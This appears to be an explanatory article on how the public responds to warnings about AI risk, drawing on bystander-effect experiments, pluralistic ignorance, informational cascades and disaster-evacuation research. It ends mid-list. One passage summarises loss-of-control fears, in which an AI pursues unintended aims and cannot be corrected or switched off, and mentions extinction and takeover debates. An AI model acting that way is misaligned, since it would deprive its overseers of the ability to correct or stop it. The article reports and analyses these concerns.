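# Public perception of AI risk and the role of social cues in whether people act on warnings

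## What counts as a warning, a social cue and acting on a warning?

Public perception of AI risk means what people outside the field believe about the harm artificial intelligence might do, and how they respond when warned of it. Researchers study it with ideas that psychologists and sociologists developed for older dangers such as fires, hurricanes and climate change. That older work found that people judge danger partly by watching how others react. In a well-known experiment, students in a room that filled with smoke were less likely to report it when they had company. The older work also found that people respond less to a danger that is abstract, distant or slow than to one they can see. Whether these findings explain the response to warnings about advanced AI is a harder question. Answering it requires careful wording, because "people ignored the warning" can describe several different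 failures.

### Four steps between a warning and an action

A warning is a statement that harm is coming, or could come, addressed to people who might do something about it. Many also contain a call, meaning a request that somebody take a particular step.

Hearing a warning, believing it, supporting a policy and acting when that takes money or effort are separate steps, and each can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. Suppose an engineer warns a riverside town that its embankment is weak. A resident may never hear the warning, or may hear it and think the engineer is exaggerating. She may believe him and still vote against a tax for a new embankment because she expects the council to waste the money. Or she may vote for the tax but never get round to carrying her own valuables upstairs.

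People don't always take these steps in that order either. The resident might back the embankment for the building jobs without believing a flood is coming, and she might leave town because everyone on her street is leaving. So evidence about one step is weak evidence about the next. Someone who tells an interviewer that she worries about AI has expressed a belief, and someone who favours a law when asked has not yet given up anything for it. Here, acting means giving up time, money, reputation or a career.

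Signatures are a borderline case. A member of the public who signs a web form spends a few seconds, while an employee of an AI company who signs a text about slowing down their own industry may be risking more. When employees of several such companies published a joint statement in July 2026, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the launch-day list under the title *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Of its 1,134 signers, 267 had withheld their names. Some may just value their privacy, but the number suggests that a fair share of the signers saw a risk in signing openly.

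### How people read danger from one another

A social cue is anything in other people's words, faces or behaviour that a person uses to judge whether there is danger and what response is acceptable. For example, a swimmer receives a social cue when she notices everyone else hurrying out of the sea, even if she doesn't yet know whether the reason is a shark or a thunderstorm.

Social cues can change behaviour through informational or normative influence. Informational influence means following others because their behaviour seems to be evidence about the facts, as when a traveller in an unfamiliar station walks with the crowd because the other passengers probably know where the exit is. Normative influence means following others to avoid disapproval or embarrassment, as when a concertgoer who found the performance dull stands to applaud because the rest of the row has. The crowd leads the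 traveller to form a belief about the exit, but the applause doesn't change the concertgoer's opinion of the performance. People trying to get a warning across need to know which influence is keeping someone quiet about the danger. Someone who is quiet because the experts look calm needs to learn that the experts are worried, while someone who fears ridicule needs to see another person speak up without being laughed at.

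A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as an office worker's assumption, which may be wrong, that her colleagues enjoy the Monday meeting. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think, usually because people hide their own views. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the term to a 1931 book by the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport and illustrates it with a lecturer asking a class for questions. Most students are lost, but they keep their hands down for fear of looking stupid, and each assumes from the other lowered hands that everyone else has understood.

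Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group share a confident but mistaken belief about what the group thinks. The term doesn't cover mere uncertainty or one person's error. Researchers detect it by comparing what the members think with what they, on average, suppose the group thinks. If 16 of 20 students are lost but the average guess in the room is that 5 are, the gap of 11 is the pluralistic ignorance. It differs from the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people resemble oneself, which appears as a correlation between a person's own view and their guess about the group. Both can occur together, as when the lost students guess 6 and the others guess 1, which still averages 5.

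Such errors can keep a rule in place after most people have stopped believing in it. Katz surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members had no private objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out, mistakenly believing that most other members objected.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* also distinguishes small groups from large populations. In a small group, people can see one another and are misled by others' calm faces. In a large population, each person can observe only a small fraction of the others, so people judge the whole by its most visible members, who are often untypical. Public opinion about AI is mainly a large-population case, although a meeting at an AI company or in a legislator's office is more like the small group.

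Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager writes to each employee separately that the office will close, every employee knows, but none can tell who else does. If she announces it with everyone in the room, each employee also sees the others hear it. This matters when acting alone is useless or embarrassing, because a person who would complain only if the others did needs to know that they are ready to complain too.

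### What the warnings about AI say, and what sceptics answer

Those who warn about advanced AI describe several overlapping dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists losing control of AI systems, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it or switch it off. People fear this most from superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might bring superintelligence about quickly. Some who worry about losing control think it could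 end in human extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long argued this, told the broadcaster TVW that superintelligence built with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to the news site Common Dreams.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answers that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. TVW reported that he sees the biggest danger as "capture and centralized control of AI", because he expects AI to mediate all the information people receive. Other critics object that doomsday talk distracts from harm AI is already doing and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Another objection is that if the United States slows down, China may build superintelligence first. Someone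 who accepts this argument has a reason not to support the policy but may be as frightened of AI as Scher is, whereas LeCun's objection is a reason not to believe the warning.

### The main warnings and calls, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023, the pause letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Elon Musk signed too and, as TAG24 recalled in *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human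 control over AI*, went on to found an AI laboratory of his own.

- 30 May 2023, the extinction statement. The signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of a similar scale. They asked for no particular measure. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, as the organisers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

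- 22 October 2025, the superintelligence statement. The signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Lifting it would require broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The institute has published totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, probably from different dates.

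- 28 July 2026, the employees' letter. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The total later passed 1,200, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

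- September 2026, Amodei's essay. Writing under his own name, Amodei declared: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek coordination worldwide.

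- 22 November 2026, Wang's post. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could hardly keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint. He urged the industry to leave its "default path", in the words that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes, and named no specific measure.

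Other calls appeared the same autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets its five central elements as the minimum Amodei thinks any effective law should contain. A group of online video makers, including Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt, started a petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

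Several of the organisers describe their purpose in terms of social cues. The Center for AI Safety wrote in 2023 that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase in 2025 about opponents of a rush to superintelligence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. A list of eminent names can be evidence that the danger is real and can also make it less embarrassing to say so. But a website does not produce common knowledge by the strict definition, because a reader learns that Hinton is worried but not whether her neighbours have read the same list. AI researchers probably come much closer to it than the public does, because they follow the same news and know that their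 colleagues do.

The requests vary more than the headlines suggest. A pause halts development of the most capable AI systems until some condition is met, while a slowdown only reduces the pace. The March 2023 letter asked for a pause, and Amodei asks for a slowdown. The employees asked only for the means to slow down, in case the world needs them. News reports described the superintelligence statement as a call for a ban, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Castanet, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang had said nothing about Meta slowing down or about governments stepping in. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects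 "pacing" because slower development would still lead to superintelligence. Someone who opposes a slowdown may therefore want a stricter rule rather than none.

Almost all of these appeals address laboratories, governments or the industry. A flood warning gives a household instructions it can follow, such as carrying valuables upstairs, but a worried reader of the pause letter had no comparable step to take. People who work at AI companies can resign, refuse a project or hold back a model. For nearly everyone else, acting on a warning about AI means taking part in politics, by writing to a representative, changing a vote, giving money or joining a march. Team Human asks for each signer's postal code to send the signature to that person's representative, so signing, which takes about a minute, is also a political act.

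## Why do groups ignore signs of danger that a person alone would report?

Latané and Darley ran the smoke-filled room experiment and described it in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Its result is an example of the bystander effect, people's tendency to help or raise the alarm less readily when other witnesses are present.

The two psychologists began studying the subject after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the attack and done nothing, a story that later proved badly inaccurate. Manning, Levine and Collins set out the errors for psychologists in 2007. According to the textbook chapter *bystander apathy*, they still called the research the story inspired "extremely persuasive", because the experiments don't depend on what happened to Genovese.

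### The smoke experiment

Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. The students waited in a small room and filled in a questionnaire. After a few minutes, the experimenters began to blow whitish smoke, actually a harmless chemical powder, through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way window. They stopped the test when somebody reported the smoke, or after six minutes if nobody did, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

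| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | 8 | 3 (38%) |

The actors glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. Nine of the ten students beside them also kept writing, even as they coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away.

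It isn't very surprising that a student defers to two people who seem unworried. The groups of three real students are more troubling, because the experimenters had told nobody in them to stay calm. To see how far these groups fell short, suppose that company made no difference and each student had the same 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone. A group would then stay silent only if all three failed to report, so the chance that at least one would speak up is

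1 − 0.25³ = 1 − 0.0156 ≈ 98.4%.

At a rate of 98 per cent, all eight groups would normally have reported the smoke, but only three did. Eight groups is a small sample, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. That rules out 98 per cent, but it doesn't quite rule out that three students together are as likely to report smoke as one student alone. Even then, the other two would not have made a report more likely.

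Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. A student alone typically saw it within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20, perhaps because people keep their eyes on their own work when they are among strangers. That delay is far too short to explain why only one of the 24 students in the groups of three reported the smoke in the first four minutes.

When the experimenters interviewed the students afterwards, those who had reported the smoke said they weren't sure it was a fire but thought it worth checking. Those who had not reported it were also unsure what it was, but they all said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two students, in different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other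 people in the room, which is hard to believe given how differently students behaved when they were alone. People probably don't recognise how much others influence them, and pollsters who ask why someone isn't worried about a danger should expect the same problem.

### Calm faces, embarrassment and shared responsibility

Psychologists usually give three explanations, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists as social influence, audience inhibition and diffusion of responsibility. Social influence here means informational influence, in which people take others' calm as a sign of safety. It can leave a whole group in pluralistic ignorance, with each member wrongly assuming that the others see no danger. Audience inhibition is normative influence, in this case the fear of making a fuss over what turns out to be steam. Diffusion of responsibility can occur even when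 a witness is sure that someone is in danger. She holds back because another witness might help, or would at least share the blame if nobody did.

All three could have influenced people in the smoke room. To isolate diffusion of responsibility, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms and had them discuss their personal problems over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The students couldn't see or hear how anyone else reacted, so they couldn't be misled by others' calm and had no reason to worry about being watched. Even so, they were less likely to go for help before the seizure ended if they thought more people were listening: 85 per cent of those who thought they were alone with the victim did so, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other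 listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four.

That is a large drop for each witness, but it might make little difference to the victim. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of going for help, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single witness. In the smoke room, by contrast, a whole group was less likely to respond than one person, at least in Latané and Darley's sample, so diffusion of responsibility is unlikely to be the full explanation there.

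Diffusion of responsibility also depends on whether the other witnesses can help. Bickman (1971), in *The effect of another bystander's ability to help on bystander intervention*, had students overhear a woman cry out that a bookcase was falling on her, then a scream and a crash. Students who believed the other witness could not help responded about as fast as those who believed they were alone. Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the seizure experiment with 179 undergraduates and sometimes included a witness with medical training. Women helped more slowly when others were present, and even more slowly when one of them had medical training, but men did not slow down significantly. People who hear a warning about AI and assume that scientists or officials are dealing with it may likewise be leaving the matter to them.

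Latané and Rodin (1969) compared friends with strangers. Men filling in a questionnaire heard a woman in the next room fall from a chair and cry out that she had hurt her foot. Of the men who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with an actor who took no notice. At least one man responded in 40 per cent of pairs of strangers and 70 per cent of pairs of friends. If the men in a pair had acted independently, at least one would have helped in 91 per cent of cases (1 − 0.3²), so friends also held each other back, though much less than strangers did. Friends share responsibility just as strangers do, but they are better at reading each other's unease and have less to fear from looking silly.

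Ross and Braband (1973) tested whether people use a companion's calm as evidence by seating students beside a man who seemed to be blind. When odourless smoke he could not have noticed came into the room, students reported it about as fast as they did alone. When they heard a scream from outside, which he could also hear, his calm slowed them down. He was no better placed to deal with a scream than with smoke, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't easily explain the difference. Informational influence does, because his calm was evidence only about the scream.

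Embarrassment is harder to isolate, since a person who can see the others can usually be seen by them. In a later experiment, published in 1976, Latané and Darley used cameras and television monitors to separate the two. A student in one room could watch another witness, knew that the other witness was watching, both, or neither. Watching and being watched each made students less likely to help than diffusion of responsibility alone did, and students helped least when both applied. All three explanations therefore seem to be partly right, and correcting a false impression of calm might not be enough to get people to act.

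Witnesses rely on one another most when they can't tell what is happening. Clark and Word (1972) staged a fall by a maintenance man. When he cried out in pain, everyone helped, whether they were alone or in groups of two or five, but far fewer did when they heard only the crash. People are also more likely to help when asked. In another experiment with a supposedly injured workman, 81 per cent of students helped if he called out for help and only 29 per cent if he groaned, though they judged his pain to be about the same in both cases.

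### How much should two calm neighbours count?

It can be reasonable to rely on other people's calm, because they may know something you don't. Suppose a tenant smells something odd and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fire in her building. She sees smoke in the hallway, which raises her estimate to 50 per cent. Two neighbours are standing there, and neither looks worried.

What their calm is worth depends on how often people stay calm during a real fire and how often they stay calm when there is none. Say the tenant assumes that each neighbour has judged the smoke independently, and that such a person would look calm in 25 per cent of real fires and 95 per cent of false alarms. (In the smoke experiment, 25 per cent is also the share of students alone who reported nothing.) By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of a fire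 given two calm neighbours is

(0.5 × 0.25²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.95²) = 0.0625 ÷ 0.965 ≈ 6.5%.

She now thinks a fire is less likely than she did before she saw any smoke. If she would call the fire brigade only when she put the chance of a fire above 10 per cent, she decides not to call.

But perhaps the neighbours haven't judged anything yet. They might be looking at each other, and at her, to see whether anyone reacts. People who are waiting look calm whether or not there is a fire, so suppose that the chance of calm in a real fire is 0.9 rather than 0.25. The same sum then gives

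(0.5 × 0.9²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.95²) = 0.81 ÷ 1.7125 ≈ 47%.

The two neighbours' calm hardly changes the estimate, so she should make the call. In the first calculation, she mistakenly treated people who were still waiting as people who had made up their minds. The neighbours can make the same mistake about her, since she looks calm too. All three might do nothing because they put the chance of danger at 6.5 per cent, when the evidence justifies 47 per cent.

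She could avoid this by asking one of them whether he has found out where the smoke is coming from. She would then know which of the two sums to use. The students in the smoke room could also have asked each other, but they were strangers and had a questionnaire to finish.

The example also shows that a group can be right to be calmer than an individual. If the neighbours had checked the boiler, the tenant would be right to relax, and a person alone who rang the fire brigade would be wasting its time. Observers can call the students' inaction a mistake only because the experimenters meant the harmless smoke to look dangerous. The students may have suspected it was harmless, since a university is unlikely to put its volunteers in danger.

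### When people copy one another in turn

If the second neighbour is calm only because the first one is, the tenant has one piece of evidence where she thinks she has two. With the figures from the first calculation, her estimate of the chance of a fire should fall from 50 per cent to about 21 per cent, not to 6.5 per cent. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out what happens when many people in a row learn from one another like this. They used the term informational cascade for a run of people who copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

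Imagine villagers below a dam who decide, one after another, whether to leave. Each has a private hint, right 70 per cent of the time, about whether the dam is safe. They can see what earlier villagers did but not the hints those villagers had.

1. The first villager has only her own hint, so she follows it.

2. The second villager can work out the first one's hint from what she did. If his own hint agrees, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

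3. If the first two made the same choice, the third villager copies them whatever her own hint is, because their choices are together stronger evidence than one hint. Her choice then reveals nothing about what she knew, so the fourth villager is in exactly the same position and copies as well. So does everyone after him.

The chance that the first two both choose correctly is 0.7² + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 59.5 per cent. The chance that they both choose wrongly is 0.3² + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they split, and the third villager is in the same position as the first. In the long run about a quarter of such villages (19.5 ÷ 79) settle on the wrong answer, and adding more villagers doesn't lower that share. If 100 villagers voted according to their own hints, the majority would almost never be wrong.

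A cascade is also fragile. Thousands of people may be making the same choice based on two hints, so one new piece of public evidence, or one person known to be better informed, can reverse that choice. People who live through such a reversal may think opinion changed overnight, although many of them had private doubts all along.

Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades in the laboratory by having people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. But people copy less than the theory implies. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind and found that participants stuck to their own evidence too often, even when following the others would have earned them more money. This makes the smoke experiment harder to explain by informational influence alone. Players in the urn game guess in a fixed order and have no reason to be embarrassed, whereas a student in the smoke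 room had to stand up in front of two strangers.

The smoke room also differs from the theory in that nobody had to take a turn. Everyone could wait, and waiting looked the same as having decided that all was well. Rendsvig (2014) built this into a formal model of unresponsive witnesses, using a logic that tracks each person's beliefs as they change. The model has three types of witness. First responders act as soon as they believe there has been an accident, city dwellers are apathetic, and hesitators look at the others when in doubt. In a group of hesitators, each privately suspects an accident and pauses to see what the rest think. Each then sees the others doing nothing, infers that they believe nothing is wrong, and drops the suspicion, so nobody acts. When Rendsvig compared the three types with the experimental record, only the hesitators gave reasonable results.

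Whether a group responds to danger depends a good deal on whether anybody acts first. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) simulated a population of 484 in which groups of 20 meet and everybody starts by doing nothing. Members then take turns, in random order, either doing what they privately want or copying what they see. Someone who copies will act with probability (n/20)^(1 − γ), where n is the number already acting and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence a small minority has. A single person acting has a 74 per cent chance of getting the next imitator to act at γ = 0.9, but a 22 per cent chance at γ = 0.5.

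When Lütz and Wardil gave minorities a strong influence in their model, a moderate amount of copying spread action further than no copying, because people who privately had no wish to act followed those who did. With too much copying, nobody started. Because people in the model can come to want what they have been doing, a population of heavy imitators ended up with no one who even privately wished to act. These results come from simulated people and depend on the model's rules, but they suggest that imitation can spread a response once someone has begun, as well as keep a group from acting.

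### How strong is the bystander effect?

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of lone witnesses would help, a drop of that size would mean that about 36 per cent would help when others were present. The effect is real but much smaller than a reader would expect from the smoke experiment.

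The bystander effect was weaker still in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which alarms them and makes them readier to step in. Other bystanders can also help against an attacker, but they add little when the task is to report smoke. The effect was also weaker when the people present knew each other, and when the others were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The often-quoted 10 per cent from the smoke experiment therefore comes from the arrangement most likely to exaggerate the effect. But someone who reads a warning about AI usually sees no attacker and can't check the danger directly. Their situation is much closer to an ambiguous emergency, in which other people's reactions matter most.

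Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander helped in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the more people were present, the more likely someone was to help. The podcast Skeptoid said this apparently overturned Latané and Darley's findings and what most psychology textbooks teach.

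That goes too far, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose 16 people watch a fight and each has only a 14 per cent chance of intervening. The chance that at least one of them intervenes is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or 91 per cent. The victim would therefore usually get help even if each witness were far less likely to intervene than he would have been alone. The camera study has no condition in which each witness is alone, so it can't show whether company made him more or less likely to act. A street fight is also noisy and easy to recognise, and according to Fischer and colleagues, the bystander effect should be weak in such situations. The footage does rule out the popular belief that crowds normally stand by and let strangers suffer.

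No one seems to have published an exact replication of the smoke experiment in a peer-reviewed journal. The psychologist Dominic Abrams ran a version for the camera that added an alarm to the smoke. The participant who was alone soon got up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. One woman explained afterwards, "I was looking for some sort of reaction from someone else." Abrams recalled that groups of only real participants were also slower than people alone, but he never wrote up the results.

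The broader effect has much better support, from dozens of experiments with seizures, falls and screams. But the figures of 75, 38 and 10 per cent come from 42 sessions at one American university in the 1960s. They have since been widely repeated, including by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cited them in *Bystander Apathy* and later compared people's response to AI with the students sitting in the smoke. Those students were in no danger, and had a questionnaire to finish and an experimenter close by. People in a burning building or in the path of a hurricane have more to lose by waiting, and they can usually talk to each other before acting.

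## What makes people act on warnings in fires, storms and floods?

People who receive a disaster warning rarely panic or obey it immediately. They usually try to find out whether it is true, whether it applies to them and what everyone else is doing about it. In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) drew on decades of research into floods, storms, earthquakes and chemical leaks to describe how people go from receiving a warning to taking a protective action (a step that reduces exposure to the danger, such as evacuating).

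### From a warning to a decision

The model begins with three kinds of information: warnings, social cues and environmental cues. Environmental cues are the sights, sounds and smells of the danger itself, such as a tornado's roar. Some dangers give no environmental cues. People can't see or smell radiation, so those near a leaking reactor depend on warnings and social cues.

A warning has no effect unless people receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, residents who listened to Spanish-language radio missed a tornado warning broadcast on an English-language station. People who do hear a warning may still not understand technical terms such as "millirem", a unit of radiation dose.

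The information people take in shapes their beliefs about the threat, the actions open to them, and the authorities and others involved. These include beliefs about who is responsible. Researchers once attributed poor earthquake preparation to residents' belief that dealing with earthquakes was mainly the federal government's job.

People then face five questions. The table shows how a family in a coastal town might answer them as a hurricane approaches.

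| Stage in the model | Question | What might settle it for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | The television forecast and a rising wind |
| Risk assessment | Could it hurt us? | An official map with their street in the flood zone |
| Protective action search | What could we do? | Advice in the warning, or the sight of neighbours packing their cars |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | A comparison of a public shelter, a cousin's house inland and staying put |
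| Protective action implementation | Do we have to do it now? | News that the bridge will close at six |

The neighbours' packing may help answer several of these questions. It suggests that other people believe the forecast and reminds the family that they could drive away. If the family can't answer a question, they work out what they need to know, who could tell them and whether they need to know it now. What they learn may send them back to an earlier question, and Lindell and Perry warn that this cycle can continue until it is too late to leave. Even a family that has decided to go may have no car, or may be waiting for a daughter across town.

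Few people go through every stage in order, and someone who trusts an official completely might leave without asking anything. The model can fit almost any sequence of events, which makes it realistic but hard to prove wrong. It is more useful as a list of points where a response can fail.

People may understand the danger and still do nothing. Perceived risk usually predicts protective action, but Lindell and Perry found that beliefs about the action itself can matter as much or more. In *Citizens' Perceptions of Flood Hazard Adjustments*, a survey of 1,115 people in the Netherlands, respondents were more likely to intend to take a flood precaution if they thought it would work, while its perceived cost made no clear difference. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* asked people about an imaginary storm and found that the best predictors of intending to evacuate were the beliefs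 that leaving would keep them safe and that they could get hurt at home. Both surveys measured intentions, which people may not carry out.

### Why people check before they leave

Milling is the talking and checking with others that people do between receiving a warning and acting on it. The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) describes what Anna Tee did when the fire alarm in her block of flats went off at four in the morning. She opened her door and saw none of her neighbours leaving. She checked the residents' Facebook group, looked through the corridor windows for smoke and went into the stairwell to see if anyone was going down. A security guard there told her it was probably a false alarm. Her checks were sensible, but any neighbour who looked out at the same time would have seen that she hadn't left either.

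Some of the most detailed evidence on milling comes from the World Trade Center attacks of 11 September 2001. A plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 a.m., and another hit the South Tower 16 minutes later. Investigators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later interviewed 803 survivors by telephone. In the North Tower, the median time before people started to leave was 3 minutes on floors up to the 76th and 5 minutes on the floors closer to the impact.

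*Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, 2005) describes what the North Tower's survivors did in those minutes. Seventy per cent talked to others, 46 per cent gathered their belongings, 30 per cent helped someone and 23 per cent went looking for someone. Only 3 per cent carried on working. Within a minute, 29 per cent had started to leave, but the share didn't reach 92 per cent until 16 minutes had passed. These figures probably leave out some of the longest delays, because the investigators could interview only people who got out. The survivors were also recalling a few confused minutes from about two years earlier.

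*Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) found that survivors took longer to leave if they had seen more signs of damage, thought the situation more serious or looked for more information. The study used path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how factors affect an outcome directly and through one another. A frightened person has more reason to find out what has happened and to look for colleagues, and both take time, so a delay is poor evidence that someone doubts a warning.

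In the South Tower of the World Trade Center, people had to decide whether to leave a building that was still undamaged. Twelve per cent of the survivors first learned of the emergency from another person, compared with 2 per cent from a telephone call, television or the public address system. Around nine o'clock an announcement told people to return to their offices. Another announcement, within a minute of the second plane's impact, told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. One worker from a floor in the 90s had started back when a supervisor said to ignore the first announcement and get out.

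About three quarters of the people above the South Tower's 78th floor, the lowest floor the plane hit, got below the impact zone before it struck. NIST estimated that 630 of the tower's occupants died, compared with roughly 1,500 in the North Tower, where nobody above the 91st floor could escape. The official announcement was wrong, and people who followed a departing colleague were safer than those who obeyed it.

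Lindell and Perry conclude that checking a warning delays action but can make people more likely to act in the end. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much time people have. Suppose a family has 12 hours before a hurricane arrives and needs 4 hours to drive inland. They can spend up to 8 hours deciding. But if every family on the coast waits that long, they will all be on the road together. If the traffic doubles the length of the drive, they should have left within 4 hours, but they won't discover this until they have already waited 8.

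Milling, or talking with others about a warning before acting on it, can also overcome pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The students in the smoke experiment also waited, but they learned almost nothing from the delay because they didn't talk.

### What people do when a fire alarm rings

People often respond to a fire alarm by milling. *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (Proulx, 1994) reports on filmed drills in four apartment buildings whose residents had received a memo about a drill that week. Residents started to leave anywhere from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes after the alarm began, and most of those who heard it started at about two and a half minutes. The drills can't show how fast the same people would move if they smelled smoke, but they do show that people can be slow to start even when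 they know an alarm is coming.

Fire engineers believe people often ignore alarms altogether, but reliable counts are hard to find, perhaps because an alarm that everybody ignores rarely leaves a record. Jelenewicz writes in *Fire Alarm Doesn't Guarantee Building Occupants Will Evacuate* that people in public buildings typically respond slowly, if they respond at all. Some don't hear the alarm, some don't recognise it, some don't know what to do, and others have heard too many false alarms.

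Distrust of alarms has a basis in experience. In Britain, 53.4 per cent of the 584,500 alarms reported in 2011–12 were not fires, according to Designing Buildings' *The causes of false fire alarms in buildings*. That count leaves out most alarms set off by things like burnt toast, because people don't report them. Someone who has heard a dozen alarms and never seen a fire can reasonably check the corridor before leaving, though fire officers advise treating every alarm as real until proved otherwise.

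Proulx and Richardson recommend in *Evacuation* that each building have a written fire safety plan, with a copy for every tenant, to help people who don't know what to do. But instruction doesn't always work. In 2003, a fire in a 36-storey government building in Chicago killed six people. Proulx and Reid (2006) found in *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* that 85 per cent of the occupants who answered a later questionnaire had received fire safety training, but only 20 per cent had understood the evacuation procedure.

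A bell also carries very little information. People who hear it learn only that there may be a fire, and they have to rely on smoke, staff or one another to find out where it is, how bad it is and which stairs are safe. Lindell and Perry observe that the fastest ways of spreading a warning, such as sirens, often provide the least detail.

Alarms can still save many lives. *Smoke Alarms and the Human Response* (2023) reports that after officials put smoke alarms outside the bedrooms of 17,000 mobile homes in the United States, about as many fires broke out as statisticians had predicted, but nobody died. Other safety measures may have contributed. It probably also helped that a family woken in a small home can see the smoke for themselves and has an obvious thing to do.

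### Who leaves before a hurricane?

Hurricanes give people days to decide, and researchers have surveyed coastal residents after many storms. Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, combined 38 studies of real hurricanes with 11 that asked people what they would do in an imaginary one. Households were consistently more likely to leave if they

- had received an official warning,
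- lived in a risk area,
- lived in a mobile home,
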